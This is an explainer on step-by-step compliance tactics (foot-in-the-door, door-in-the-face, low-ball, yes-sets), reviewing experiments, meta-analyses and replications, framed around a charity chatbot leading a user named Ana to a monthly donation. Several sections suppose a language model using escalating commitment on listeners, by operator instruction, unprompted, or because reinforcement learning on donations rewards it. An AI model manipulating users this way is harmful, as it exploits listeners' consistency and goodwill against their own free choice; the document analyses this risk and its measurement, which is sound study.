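# Foot-in-the-door and other step-by-step commitment tactics in language-model persuaders

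## What step-by-step commitment tactics are

Step-by-step commitment tactics are ways of getting someone to agree to a large request by first getting an answer to something else, usually something small. Social psychologists have studied them since the 1960s, mostly by telephoning strangers or stopping them in the street. A chatbot can use these tactics too, because they require only conversation.

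Suppose a river charity puts a chatbot on its website, and a visitor named Ana asks it whether she can swim by the old bridge this weekend. The chatbot gives her the latest water reading and asks whether she cares about clean rivers. She says yes (first agreement). It asks whether somebody should test the water every month so that swimmers know how clean it is, and she says yes again (second agreement). It then asks her to sign a petition for monthly tests, which takes ten seconds, and she signs (third agreement). The chatbot thanks her for standing up for the river and asks whether five euros a month would be a fair contribution from someone who wants the tests to happen. She supposes so (fourth agreement). Finally, it asks her to give five euros a month herself, starting today, and she types in her card number (fifth agreement).

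The chatbot is the persuader, the party that tries to change what someone believes or does. Ana is the listener, and the monthly donation is the final request, the persuader's goal from the start. Her agreements progress from a feeling to an opinion, a signature, a sum of money and a payment. Leading a listener through increasingly specific agreements within one conversation is called commitment escalation. It combines older, simpler tactics, which psychologists have mostly studied one at a time.

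### The tactics, by order and size of request

The petition is an example of the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which a persuader makes a small request first so that the listener is more likely to grant a larger one later. Freedman and Fraser named the tactic in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). The two requests are separate, so Ana could have signed the petition and closed the window without any obligation to the charity.

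Door-in-the-face reverses the order of the requests. The chatbot would first ask Ana for fifty euros a month, an amount she is expected to refuse, and then ask for five, the actual goal. She has made no earlier commitment to contradict, so if the tactic works, it must work in some other way. Macmillan's *Four Compliance Techniques*, a textbook table, attributes it to reciprocity, in which the persuader appears to make a concession and the listener feels she should make a small one in return.

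In a low-ball, the persuader wins agreement to a deal and then reveals a cost that makes it worse. Ana agrees to give five euros and only then learns that the charity's smallest monthly gift is eight. Burger and Caputo (2015) describe a car dealer's version, in which buyer and salesperson settle on a price and the salesperson shortly afterwards "discovers" that the owner would lose money on it, so the car will cost $500 more. The buyer faces a single request whose price rises. The persuader also has to hold something back, whereas a persuader using foot-in-the-door can state each request openly.

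A yes-set is a series of questions that are easy to agree with. Ana's first two answers came from one. *The Yes-Set*, a chapter on interviewing patients, recommends that clinicians ask questions the patient will probably answer with yes, early on and throughout the interview, to build trust between them. A yes-set can therefore be honest or manipulative, and its form alone doesn't show which. Door-to-door salespeople use a variant called the "four walls", in which the questions lead up to the product. A seller might ask whether a good education is important for the customer's children, then present the product after a few more answers of that kind. By then, refusing would seem inconsistent with what the customer has just said.

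The statements people first agree with may not need to concern the product. Across five studies, Pandelaere, Briers and colleagues (2010) found that people were more likely to comply with a request after agreeing with a series of unrelated statements. They call this the mere-agreement effect. They argue that people who keep agreeing with someone come to see that person as similar to themselves, which makes them more willing to do that person a favour.

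| Tactic | What comes first | Answer the persuader wants to it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | A small request | Yes | A larger, separate request |
| Door-in-the-face | A request larger than the persuader wants granted | No | The smaller request actually wanted |
| Low-ball | The final request on attractive terms | Yes | The same request at a higher cost |
| Yes-set | Several questions that are easy to agree with | Yes, repeatedly | The final request |

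In a review of research on commitment and consistency, Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group the foot-in-the-door, the low-ball and the four walls together because each uses a small preparatory act to make people more likely to accept a more demanding request afterwards. Door-in-the-face doesn't fit that description, because the listener has agreed to nothing when the persuader makes the final request. It is included here mainly as the natural alternative to foot-in-the-door, since a persuader with a small request and a large one has to choose which to make first.

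### The comparison that defines the effect

Ana gave five euros a month, but nothing in her conversation shows that the steps had anything to do with it. People who visit a river charity's website may be quite willing to give when somebody asks. The effect of a foot-in-the-door is a difference between two groups of listeners:

effect = share who grant the final request after a small request − share who grant the final request when the persuader makes it alone

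Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random, so that the groups are similar. Suppose 40 of 100 visitors set up a donation after the full sequence of requests. If 30 of another 100 donate when the chatbot simply asks them to, the sequence has raised the donation rate by 10 percentage points. If 40 donate, it has made no difference, and if 50 donate, it has lowered the rate by 10 points. Without the second group, a high rate of agreement after the full sequence can't show whether the sequence helped.

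A subtler mistake is to count only the people who agreed to the small request. Suppose that 80 of the 100 visitors sign the petition and that all 40 donors are among them. Half of the signers donated, which looks like a gain of 10 percentage points over a group in which 40% donated when asked directly. The true effect is zero, because 40 of 100 visitors donated either way, and the signers were simply more willing to donate to begin with. This mistake is easy to make with chat logs, because people who dislike where a conversation is going tend to leave it, so those who remain at the fifth question are more receptive than the group that started. The donation rate therefore has to be calculated from everyone who received the small request, whether or not they agreed to it.

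Guéguen, Joule and colleagues (2013), in *Repeating “Yes” in a First Request and Compliance with a Later Request*, ran an experiment that shows the value of a good comparison group. A young woman approached 90 men walking alone in a town in Brittany and asked them all to take home a 45-question survey on their eating habits, fill it in and post it back. A third of the men heard only that request. The others first answered eight quick questions about odd jobs in the home, which the researchers had chosen to draw a yes from half of these men ("Have you ever assembled a storage unit?") and a no from the other half ("Have you ever installed a solar water-heater?").

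Of the men who heard only the final request, 30% agreed. Agreement rose to 60% among men who had first answered a series of questions with "no", and to 83.3% among those who had answered with "yes". The 30-point increase from answering a short survey at all is an ordinary foot-in-the-door effect. Saying "yes" appears to add another 23.3 points. Without the group that said "no", the full 53.3-point increase would have seemed to come from the yes-set.

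Each group had only 30 men, so the 23.3-point difference is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval running from about 1 point to about 45. Guéguen and colleagues also report how many men agreed to take the survey, but not how many posted it back. No group answered neutral questions, such as what time they usually go to bed, so it is unclear whether saying yes raises compliance or saying no lowers it. And because home repairs have no bearing on eating habits, a refusal would not have contradicted anything the men had said. The experiment therefore tests repeated agreement and does not closely imitate the salesman, whose questions lead up to his product.

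The other tactics need the same subtraction, with a second group suited to each. For a low-ball, that group hears the full terms from the start, and for door-in-the-face, it hears only the smaller request. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested door-in-the-face in 1975 by asking people to chaperone young offenders on a day trip to the zoo. When this was the only request, 17% agreed. Among people who had first refused to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, 50% agreed. In a third group, which heard the large request described but didn't have to answer it, 25% agreed. This suggests that refusing the large request increases agreement more than just hearing about it does.

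### Why a small agreement might lead to a large one

The oldest explanation is self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It holds that people often infer their own attitudes as a bystander would, by looking at what they have just done. Because nobody paid or pressured Ana to sign the petition, she concludes that she must be someone who stands up for rivers, and that such a person would donate.

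If this is right, an obvious outside reason for the first act should spoil the effect, and Miron Zuckerman and colleagues found in 1979 that it did. They telephoned people for a five-minute interview, offering half of them $1.50, and two days later had a different caller ask for a 25-minute one. Of those who had done the short interview for nothing, 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those offered money and 45% of people who had received no earlier call. A later result fits the theory badly. Donald Gorassini and James Olson (1995) measured self-image and compliance in the same people. The small favour raised both on average, but the people who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were not the ones who agreed to the later request.

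The second account, consistency, makes a weaker assumption, that people dislike contradicting a commitment. Isenberg and Brauer describe commitments as acts that bind people to future behaviour. They trace the force of commitments to people's wish to stay consistent with their values, past behaviour and self-image, and with how they present themselves to others. Ana's view of herself need not have changed. She may simply find it awkward to refuse five euros a line or two after saying that five euros is fair.

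If this account is right, the tactic should work better on people who care more about being consistent. Cialdini and two colleagues measured that preference in 1995, then asked participants to fill in a 50-item questionnaire. Some were asked three quick questions about television first. Among people with a strong preference for consistency, 66% agreed after the quick questions and 50% agreed without them. Among the rest, the figures were 68% and 71%, so the quick questions did not raise agreement. These results fit the prediction, but each high-preference group had only about 50 people, so the 16-point gap could be due to chance.

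The two accounts predict different effects in a chatbot conversation. If a small agreement changes the listener's self-image, the listener should be more likely to agree to anyone's next request, even days later. Many of the human experiments did leave several days between requests, but it is a little hard to believe that one small favour changes someone's self-image for that long, when people grant and refuse requests all week. Consistency requires only that the listener remembers the commitment. In a chat, the commitment is a few minutes old and still on the screen, and the persuader can quote it word for word. On theory alone, then, consistency seems the likelier mechanism in a conversation such as Ana's. The similarity that Pandelaere and colleagues propose would also contribute, because the same persuader obtains the small agreements and makes the final request.

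### When the persuader is a language model

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and a chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation. An operator may prompt a chatbot to use a commitment tactic by giving it written instructions such as "Get a small yes before you mention money." The chatbot may also use the tactic without being told to, whether the operator gives it only a goal, such as raising donations, or no persuasive goal at all. The text it learned from contains plenty of sales advice, so it could have learned the tactic there.

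Or a developer may train the model to persuade by reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Nobody has to describe a tactic to the model. If the reward is based on donations, and asking for a signature first happens to bring in more of them, training will favour asking for a signature first.

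Anyone judging such a system has to ask whether the tactic works, whether the model uses it, and whether anyone can detect it. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence on one is often poor evidence on the others.

Efficacy is how much a tactic changes what listeners believe or do, compared with a stated alternative. Measuring it requires a comparison of the kind set out above, with the model itself making the requests, because results from a young woman making requests on a street in Brittany may not carry over to text on a screen. Evidence that a model persuades people does not establish that the tactic works. A chatbot may raise a lot of money because its replies are well informed and patient, while its small requests contribute nothing.

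A model's propensity to use the tactic is how often the tactic appears in its conversations. Researchers can measure this by counting, even if no listener changes their mind. The result depends heavily on the set-up. A model that makes a series of escalating requests when instructed to has shown only that it can, while an operator who never gives that instruction needs to know what the model does without it. Propensity can also differ from efficacy. A model might open every conversation with easy questions that persuade nobody, which would be tiresome but fairly harmless. If a model almost never uses a sequence that works very well, the danger comes mostly from people who instruct it to.

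How easily an observer can spot the tactic depends on how much of the exchange they see. In Ana's case, all the steps are in one short transcript, and a reader who knows the pattern will spot it. If the same steps were spread over a week of separate chats, they would look like a question about rivers, a petition and, some days later, an ordinary appeal for money. Even the complete transcript leaves some doubt about whether the petition was a tactic, because a charity that really wants monthly water tests has good reason to circulate a petition for its own sake, in the same words.

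## How strongly the foot-in-the-door tactic works on people

Foot-in-the-door raises compliance a little on average, and the gain depends heavily on how the persuader uses it. Its reputation is based on two experiments published in 1966, in which it raised compliance much more than it usually has since.

### The experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser ran their first experiment by telephone, with 156 women from the directory of Palo Alto, California. The final request was to let five or six men from a consumer group spend two hours in the woman's home, counting and classifying her household products. One group of women heard only this request. The others had taken a call from the same organisation three days earlier. In that call, some women answered a few questions about household soaps. Others agreed to answer questions, but the caller said he was only lining up respondents and asked them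 nothing. The rest heard a description of the organisation and its survey, without any request.

| First call | Women | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the soap questions | 36 | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but heard no questions | 36 | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organisation and its survey | 36 | 27.8% |
| No first call | 36 | 22.2% |

Answering the soap questions raised agreement by 30.6 percentage points over no call. The groups were small, and the 95% interval runs from about 9 points to about 52, so the tactic worked here, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Agreeing to answer questions that were never asked raised agreement by only 11.1 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero. Twelve women accepted the visit after only agreeing to answer questions, compared with 10 after only listening. This is almost no evidence that verbal agreement has an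 effect by itself, which matters for chatbots because they mostly get verbal agreement from users.

About a third of the women who received the small request refused it, and none of them later agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser rightly kept them in the figures, but including them lowers the measured effect. If these women would have refused the visit anyway, the whole 30.6-point gain came from the other two thirds, among whom the gain was about 46 points (30.6 divided by two thirds). A persuader therefore has good reason to make the first request very easy to accept.

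In the second experiment, researchers went door to door in Palo Alto and made one of four small requests to most of the householders in the study. Two weeks later, different researchers asked all the householders to let them put a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide much of the house. These researchers didn't know which small request a household had received.

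| Small request | Households | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Display a three-inch safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition for safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Display a three-inch "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The famous 76% figure comes from the one small request that matched the large sign in both topic and task. The other small requests all produced between 47% and 48%, still about 31 points more than no earlier request. The petition about California's beauty did as well as the petition about safe driving, even though it shared neither topic nor task with the large sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested an early form of the self-perception account, in which people who comply may come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things, whatever the cause.

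These figures are less certain than they look because the researchers assigned whole blocks to a condition, so neighbours received the same small request. Since neighbours tend to resemble each other and talk to each other, the 112 households provide less information than 112 individually assigned people would. A confidence interval that ignores this is too narrow.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post by a psychology teacher who went back to the original paper, questions whether the study illustrates foot-in-the-door at all, if the effect is supposed to depend on agreeing to the first request. The paper's compliance rates cover everyone the researchers approached, including people who refused the small request. The paper reports only that acceptance did not differ much between the small requests, although secondary accounts often say that nearly everyone accepted.

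The rates in this experiment measure the effect of making a small request first, but they don't show whether agreeing to that request caused the effect. No group received a visit without a request, so some of the effect may have come simply from an earlier visit by a polite stranger about signs or petitions.

### What the reviews found

Dozens of experiments had followed by the end of the 1970s. William DeJong reviewed them in 1979 and favoured self-perception as the explanation, although he weighed the studies by judgement without calculating an average effect. Most later reviews are meta-analyses, which combine the numerical results of many studies.

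Several of them report the effect as a correlation, *r*, between whether a person received the small request first and whether that person granted the final one. It is 0 if people grant the final request equally often with or without the small one, and 1 if everyone who received the small request grants the final one and nobody else does.

Arthur Beaman and colleagues published the first meta-analysis in 1983, covering fifteen years of research. They found a real but weak effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. A weak effect tested in small groups produces many such failures by chance. Suppose the true compliance rates are 45% without the small request and 55% with it, and each experiment has 36 people per group, as the telephone experiment did. About one experiment in five would show no gain or a loss, and most of the others would show a gain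 too small to pass a standard significance test. The failures are therefore about as consistent with a weak effect that is present everywhere as with a strong effect that appears only under certain conditions.

Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, looked for the conditions under which foot-in-the-door works best. Even under the best conditions they could identify, its correlation with compliance was only 0.17. The figure for door-in-the-face, under its own best conditions, was 0.15. They also criticised the theories behind the tactics. Self-perception theory implies that a more effortful first favour should work better, because people learn more about themselves from it. They found no such relationship and concluded that the theory was seriously flawed.

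In 1986 Edward Fern and two colleagues in marketing research again found a small average gain. In 1999 Jerry Burger asked a more useful question, how the effect changes with the details of the procedure, and ran separate meta-analyses to answer it. In 2005 Alexandre Pascual and Nicolas Guéguen compared foot-in-the-door with door-in-the-face, which starts with an excessive request instead of a small one, across 22 studies and found no reliable difference. On these averages, a persuader who could use either tactic would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

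The newest estimate is somewhat higher. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 217 effects of a first good deed on later behaviour. Most kinds of study showed no dependable tendency for one good deed to lead to another. The exception was foot-in-the-door experiments with prosocial requests (to help, volunteer or give to charity), where the difference was 0.44 standard deviations (95% interval 0.29 to 0.59). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, not far above the figure from forty years earlier.

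Ferguson and colleagues left out requests with no moral content, such as taking part in market research, so their average applies better to a charity's chatbot than to a shop's. The average would also be too high if researchers were more likely to publish studies in which the tactic worked.

### From a correlation to a compliance rate

A correlation of 0.17 means little to someone who runs a website or has to regulate one. If the two groups are the same size, it converts into compliance rates with one formula:

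gap between the groups = 2 × *r* × √(average compliance × (1 − average compliance))

With *r* = 0.10 and average compliance of 50%, the square root is 0.5 and the gap is 10 percentage points, so the groups comply at 45% and 55%. With average compliance of 10%, the square root is 0.3 and the gap is 6 points.

| Correlation | Rates when average compliance is 50% | Rates when average compliance is 10% |
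|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45% and 55% | 7% and 13% |
| 0.17 | 41.5% and 58.5% | 5% and 15% |

So the same correlation can describe quite different practical results. At *r* = 0.10, a charity that turns from direct requests to the two-step version would gain 10 donors per 100 people if about half of them give, and only 6 per 100 if about a tenth do. But in the second case, the number of donors almost doubles. (This assumes that the correlation stays the same as requests become harder to grant, and nothing guarantees that it does.)

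A common textbook claim, found in Macmillan's *7.5 Compliance*, is that the tactic "often doubles or even triples" the share of people who agree to a moderate request. This is reasonable for requests that the great majority refuse but badly misleading for others. The safe-driving sign more than quadrupled agreement, from 16.7% to 76%. By the same conversion, though, the 1984 meta-analysis's correlation of 0.17 means the rate doubles only when about 14% of people or fewer would agree to a direct request. If 40% would agree anyway, the rate rises by less than half.

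Running the formula backwards converts the 1966 results to correlations, the scale used in the reviews. The small safe-driving sign had a correlation of about 0.59 with agreeing to the large one, more than three times the later estimate for good conditions. The correlation was about 0.32 for answering the soap questions and about 0.12 for only agreeing to answer them. That last result was the weakest in 1966 and is the most typical of later findings.

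For prosocial requests, if half of all people comply overall, Ferguson and colleagues' average effect would mean about 60% compliance with the tactic and 40% without it. The ends of their interval correspond to gaps of roughly 14 and 28 percentage points. An effect of this size would be valuable to a persuader that could rely on it, particularly one that could hold thousands of conversations at once.

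### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Burger attributes the uneven results to a small request setting off several psychological processes at once, some of which make people more likely to agree to the larger request and some less likely. The details of the procedure determine which processes have the stronger effect.

Burger found a stronger effect when people carry out the small request than when they only agree to it, which fits the telephone experiment. This would be expected from both self-perception and consistency, since a completed act is harder to dismiss than a polite yes.

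Burger also concluded that the first request should take more than minimal effort, whereas the 1984 meta-analysis found no link between effort and effect. The two can both be right if effort helps up to the point where people start to refuse. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested requests on either side of that point in *To comply or not comply* (1975). Some participants first received a small request, and others a large one that people were expected to turn down. A different public-service organisation then asked everyone to answer 30 questions. Compliance was 51.9% after the small request, 33.3% among people who had received no earlier request, and 21.9% after the large one, so asking for too much at first made people less likely to comply than not asking at all.

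This can be reconciled with door-in-the-face, in which a refusal is supposed to make the next request more successful, because the second request came from another organisation and participants had no concession to return. On the self-perception account, their recent refusal led them to see themselves as people who say no to surveys.

Burger found that the foot-in-the-door tactic works better when the persuader labels the listener as helpful or supportive after the first request. In a 1973 study by Robert Kraut, canvassers told some householders who gave to a charity that they were generous. When a second charity came round later, those householders gave more than donors who had heard no such remark. The chatbot uses the same kind of praise when it thanks Ana for "standing up for the river", which takes only one sentence.

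Paying people to agree to the first request weakens the tactic, as it did in Miron Zuckerman's telephone interviews. The 1984 meta-analysis likewise found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. Offering a discount code for answering three questions could therefore make the questions less effective as preparation for a sale, although the discount might sell the product on its own. Pressure may also weaken the tactic. According to *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022), a study of people who wear a ribbon in support of blood donation, a first act commits people only if they feel free to refuse it.

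The evidence on whether the two requests need to be similar is less consistent. In the sign experiment, a small request worked clearly better when it matched the large one in both topic and task, but matching only one gave no advantage. *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976) tested whether a small request helps only if it concerns the same issue as the large one, and found that the issue made no difference. Burger's review suggests that the tactic works well when the final request continues the first task, as when someone who has answered a few questions is asked to answer more.

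In the 1976 experiment, a persuasive message and a small request also had a cumulative effect on compliance when both requests concerned the same issue. This is relevant to chatbots because they rarely make a request without arguing for it. The tactic may add to the effect of a good argument, but comparing a bare request with a sequence full of arguments would mistake some of the arguments' effect for that of the small steps.

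Researchers have also disagreed about whether the request has to serve a good cause. The 1984 meta-analysis concluded that both foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face need a prosocial topic to work. James Dillard, who co-wrote it, later tested this with Jerold Hale in *Prosocialness and sequential request compliance techniques* (1992). People complied at different rates depending on how prosocial the final request was, but this had no demonstrable effect on how well either tactic worked. An experiment that varies the cause is better evidence than a comparison between studies that differ in many other ways. But a single failure to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and there is less evidence that the tactics work for commercial persuaders than for charitable ones.

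### When the tactic backfires

The most important condition for a chatbot is who makes the final request and how soon it follows the first. The 1984 meta-analysis found the effect of foot-in-the-door unrelated to the time between the requests, while Burger regarded time as important. Both can be right if delay matters only when the same person makes both requests, because an average over all studies would hide that effect.

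In 1999, Tanya Chartrand, Burger and a colleague varied both the timing of the final request and who made it. It came either immediately after the small request or two days later, and from either the same person or someone new. The tactic backfired only when the same person made both requests with no delay. People in that group agreed to the final request less often than people who had heard only that request.

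The likely reason is irritation. Someone who has just done a favour and is at once asked for a bigger one by the same person can recognise the tactic, and may also feel that the other person now owes them something. Psychologists call the resulting resistance reactance, the urge to push back when one's freedom to choose seems threatened. A different requester doesn't provoke it, because that person hasn't received a favour yet. After two days, the first favour no longer looks like a setup for the second request.

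People differ in how they respond to the foot-in-the-door tactic. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, describe a reverse effect, in which agreeing to the small request makes people less likely to grant the large one. They connect this effect to preference for consistency, a trait that Robert Cialdini measured in 1995. They note that a strong preference can enhance the tactic's effect and that too short a delay between requests can provoke resistance and weaken it. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if the tactic moves some people towards the request and others away from it.

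A small favour might also backfire by making people feel that they have done their part. A good deed seems to give people permission to behave less well afterwards, an effect called moral licensing. Its online version is slacktivism, in which people like a charity's post instead of donating. The risk appears slight here. The 2025 meta-analysis *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* reports that Ferguson and colleagues found an average licensing effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, with foot-in-the-door studies excluded. They also found licensing dependable only in studies that measured later bad behaviour, such as cheating. Ana is more likely to refuse the river charity because the chatbot keeps asking her for things than because signing its petition has used up her goodwill.

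### One persuader, one conversation

If Burger's review is right, nearly every feature of a chat session with a single persuader weakens the foot-in-the-door tactic, so it should produce little or no gain in compliance, and quite possibly a loss. The same party makes every request, and the final one follows the first within minutes, sometimes seconds. The listener's earlier agreement is often only verbal, such as "yes, I care about clean rivers", and that kind of agreement had the least effect in the 1966 experiments.

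A persuader can improve its chances within a single conversation by praising the listener, asking for a small act instead of an opinion, or making the final request a continuation of what the listener has already done. The river charity's chatbot uses the second method when it has Ana sign the petition. It does less well on the third, because giving money is a different task from signing a petition, even if both are for the same river. A chatbot that wants people to complete a long questionnaire is much better suited to the third method, since it can keep asking questions.

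Asking twice in a row can evidently work when people carry out the first request and the second asks for more of the same activity. In the questionnaire experiment on the street in Brittany, the same young woman made both requests with no pause between them, and agreement still doubled among the men who had kept answering "no". Burger's prediction, based on timing and requester alone, was that agreement would stay flat or fall. But the men had already done what the first request asked, and the second asked for more of it. The same was true of Cialdini's television questions, although they seemed to help only with people who had a strong preference for consistency.

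The best guess from the human evidence is that a series of purely verbal agreements ending in a request for money has an average effect near zero. This guess is rough because nearly all of the experiments used one small request and one large one, whereas commitment escalation may involve four or five steps, each only slightly larger than the last. Smaller steps might give the listener less to resent, or more chances to notice the pattern.

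All of these listeners were also dealing with another person. People resist a second request partly because they feel someone is taking advantage of them, and comply partly because they don't want to disappoint that person face to face. Both motives may be weaker when the request comes from software. If software reduces the resentment more than the politeness, the tactic could work better in a chat than Burger's review suggests. If people find a chatbot easy to refuse, the tactic could work even less well.

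## Which of these findings have been replicated

A modern study has replicated the door-in-the-face effect. A web search found no comparable test of foot-in-the-door, in person or online, although one may exist. The largest test of cognitive dissonance, a theory that could explain why people stick to their commitments, did not find the effect the theory's supporters expected.

Replicating a study means repeating it with new participants. The result is easier to trust if the researchers preregister the study by publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. These practices became common in psychology only in the 2010s, decades after the classic compliance experiments.

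### Foot-in-the-door and low-ball

According to its front page, *Has this study been replicated?*, the FLoRA Replication Atlas is a database of replications covering more than 4,400 original findings. Its list of *Studies published in the 1960s* includes Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment but not Freedman and Fraser's work on foot-in-the-door. That omission means little, since the list has only 11 studies and, as the atlas's maintainers point out, a missing record means they have indexed no attempt, not that an attempt failed. Foot-in-the-door has probably never been tested in a preregistered replication.

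Dozens of teams tested the foot-in-the-door tactic after 1966, with new requests and in new places. These looser replications are the reason to think the tactic has some effect. But most were small and none were preregistered, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

In the best-known low-ball experiment, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1978, researchers telephoned students and asked them to take part in a study that started at 7 a.m. When the caller mentioned the time first, 31% agreed. When the caller mentioned it only after the student had said yes, 56% stuck to their agreement. On the morning of the study, 24% of the first group and 53% of the second turned up. Attendance is better evidence than verbal agreement, but each group had only about 30 students.

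Burger and Caputo found in their 2015 meta-analysis that the low-ball tactic reliably raises compliance. None of the 64 studies in the atlas's *Studies published in the 1970s* is a low-ball study, so the case for the tactic, like that for foot-in-the-door, depends on pooling older experiments.

One result suggests that low-ball suits a chatbot better than foot-in-the-door. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found in 1981 that low-ball worked when the person who made the first request also revealed the added burden, but not when someone else did. Foot-in-the-door, by contrast, can backfire when the same person makes both requests in quick succession.

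### The replication of door-in-the-face

*Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) repeated Cialdini's 1975 door-in-the-face experiment on another continent. Some participants heard the final request after refusing an extreme one, some heard only the final request, and some heard it after a different, similarly small request.

People who had refused the extreme request were more likely to agree to the smaller one than people in either of the other groups. Compliance was about as high as in 1975, when roughly half of those who refused the large request agreed to the smaller one. The third group heard two small requests in a row, to control for the possibility that people might agree to a second request simply because the conversation has gone on longer. They agreed less often than people who heard the large request first, so the persuader's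 retreat seems to make the difference. Genschow and colleagues take this as support for the reciprocity explanation.

In *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the replicators acknowledge that their study is only one replication of one finding.

A replication of door-in-the-face is not evidence for foot-in-the-door, because in foot-in-the-door the listener agrees to the first request and the persuader concedes nothing. A strong norm of reciprocity could even work against foot-in-the-door, since the listener has already done the chatbot a favour, such as signing its petition. Door-in-the-face suits a single conversation, because the same persuader has to make the large request and then retreat to a smaller one. However, an experiment with human requesters can't show whether people feel they owe software a concession.

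### A large test of cognitive dissonance

The consistency account assumes that people dislike contradicting a commitment. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance offers a reason. Acting against one's own opinion is unpleasant, and people can relieve the discomfort by changing the opinion to match the act.

In the usual experiment, students write arguments for a policy they oppose. Researchers remind some of them that they are free to refuse and tell the others to write. The students who feel free to refuse have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and move further towards the policy. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found this effect in 1983. The difference was very large, at 2.40 standard deviations, but they had only ten people in each group.

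Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), a registered report with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories told students that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and needed arguments in favour. In the free-choice group, an experimenter reminded each student that taking part was voluntary, asked if they were willing, and gave them a form to sign. Another group had the same free choice but wrote about other topics that a university committee might look into.

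| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded of free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder clearly made students feel freer, by 0.77 standard deviations, but it didn't change their opinions. The two groups that argued for the policy differed by −0.03 standard deviations in their support for it afterwards (95% interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any benefit of free choice here is tiny. Arguing for the policy did have an effect, as students who freely did so ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than students who wrote about something else.

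These results weaken the consistency account, which holds that free choice makes a commitment binding. They also fit poorly with self-perception theory, which predicts that a forced or paid act counts for less.

The experiment by Vaidis and colleagues measured private opinions and didn't include a later, larger request. People can keep a commitment out of embarrassment without changing their minds. The results therefore don't rule out this social version of the consistency account, mainly because the experiment didn't test it.

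It is also unclear why arguing for the policy made students more favourable to it. Students who argued for it felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other topics, as dissonance theory predicts. But within the free-choice group that argued for it, the students who felt most conflicted tended to be the least favourable afterwards, the opposite of what the theory implies. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons for the policy. If so, a chatbot might persuade Ana a little by asking her why clean rivers matter, even if her earlier agreements have no effect.

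### The dispute over the result

Several psychologists published commentaries on the replication, and members of the replication team replied in Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), *When Replication Fails*.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones raise the most serious objection, which is that students who were told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. They may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would explain why both groups changed their opinions by about the same amount. In another commentary, Pauer and colleagues plausibly attribute this sense of freedom to modern consent forms, which stress that participation is voluntary, so students now arrive knowing that they can refuse.

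Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which the group with little choice had felt even freer, yet the researchers who ran them still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. This is a fair reply to anyone who trusts the older studies, but it is less useful to Sleegers and colleagues, who go on to argue that those studies are unreliable. The objection could therefore still be right, and an experiment with several levels of choice could test it.

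Pauer and colleagues also reanalysed the data and found that, among students who had argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues reply that this analysis was unplanned and shows only a correlation. Students who strongly opposed higher fees may have both felt less free while writing and been harder to persuade.

The Harmon-Joneses also raised less convincing explanations, including the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short unrelated task at the start. The pandemic should also have removed the effect of arguing for the policy, but that effect remained. And if a brief task beforehand were enough to abolish dissonance, people would hardly ever experience it in ordinary life, where they have nearly always just been doing something else. Sleegers and colleagues doubt that anyone would have raised such points if the replication had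 succeeded.

### Why older averages are probably too high

Published results exaggerate an effect when experiments are small and only the successful ones reach a journal. Suppose foot-in-the-door raises compliance from 45% to 55%, and each team tests it with 36 people per group. The gap has to reach 25 percentage points to count as statistically significant. About one team in eight would get such a gap by luck, and the average gap among those teams would be about 29 points. If journals published only those teams' results, the effect would appear almost three times as large as it is.

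Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment found a gain of 30.6 points. If the true gain were only 10 points, a published success with groups of the same size would typically report a gain very close to that. This doesn't prove that the true gain is 10 points, but a single experiment of this size can't rule it out.

Researchers can also inflate an effect by choosing what to compare after seeing the results. Suppose the tactic does nothing, and a researcher tests four different small requests against the same control group. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant gain by luck, so the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. If the researcher reports only that one, readers can't know about the other three.

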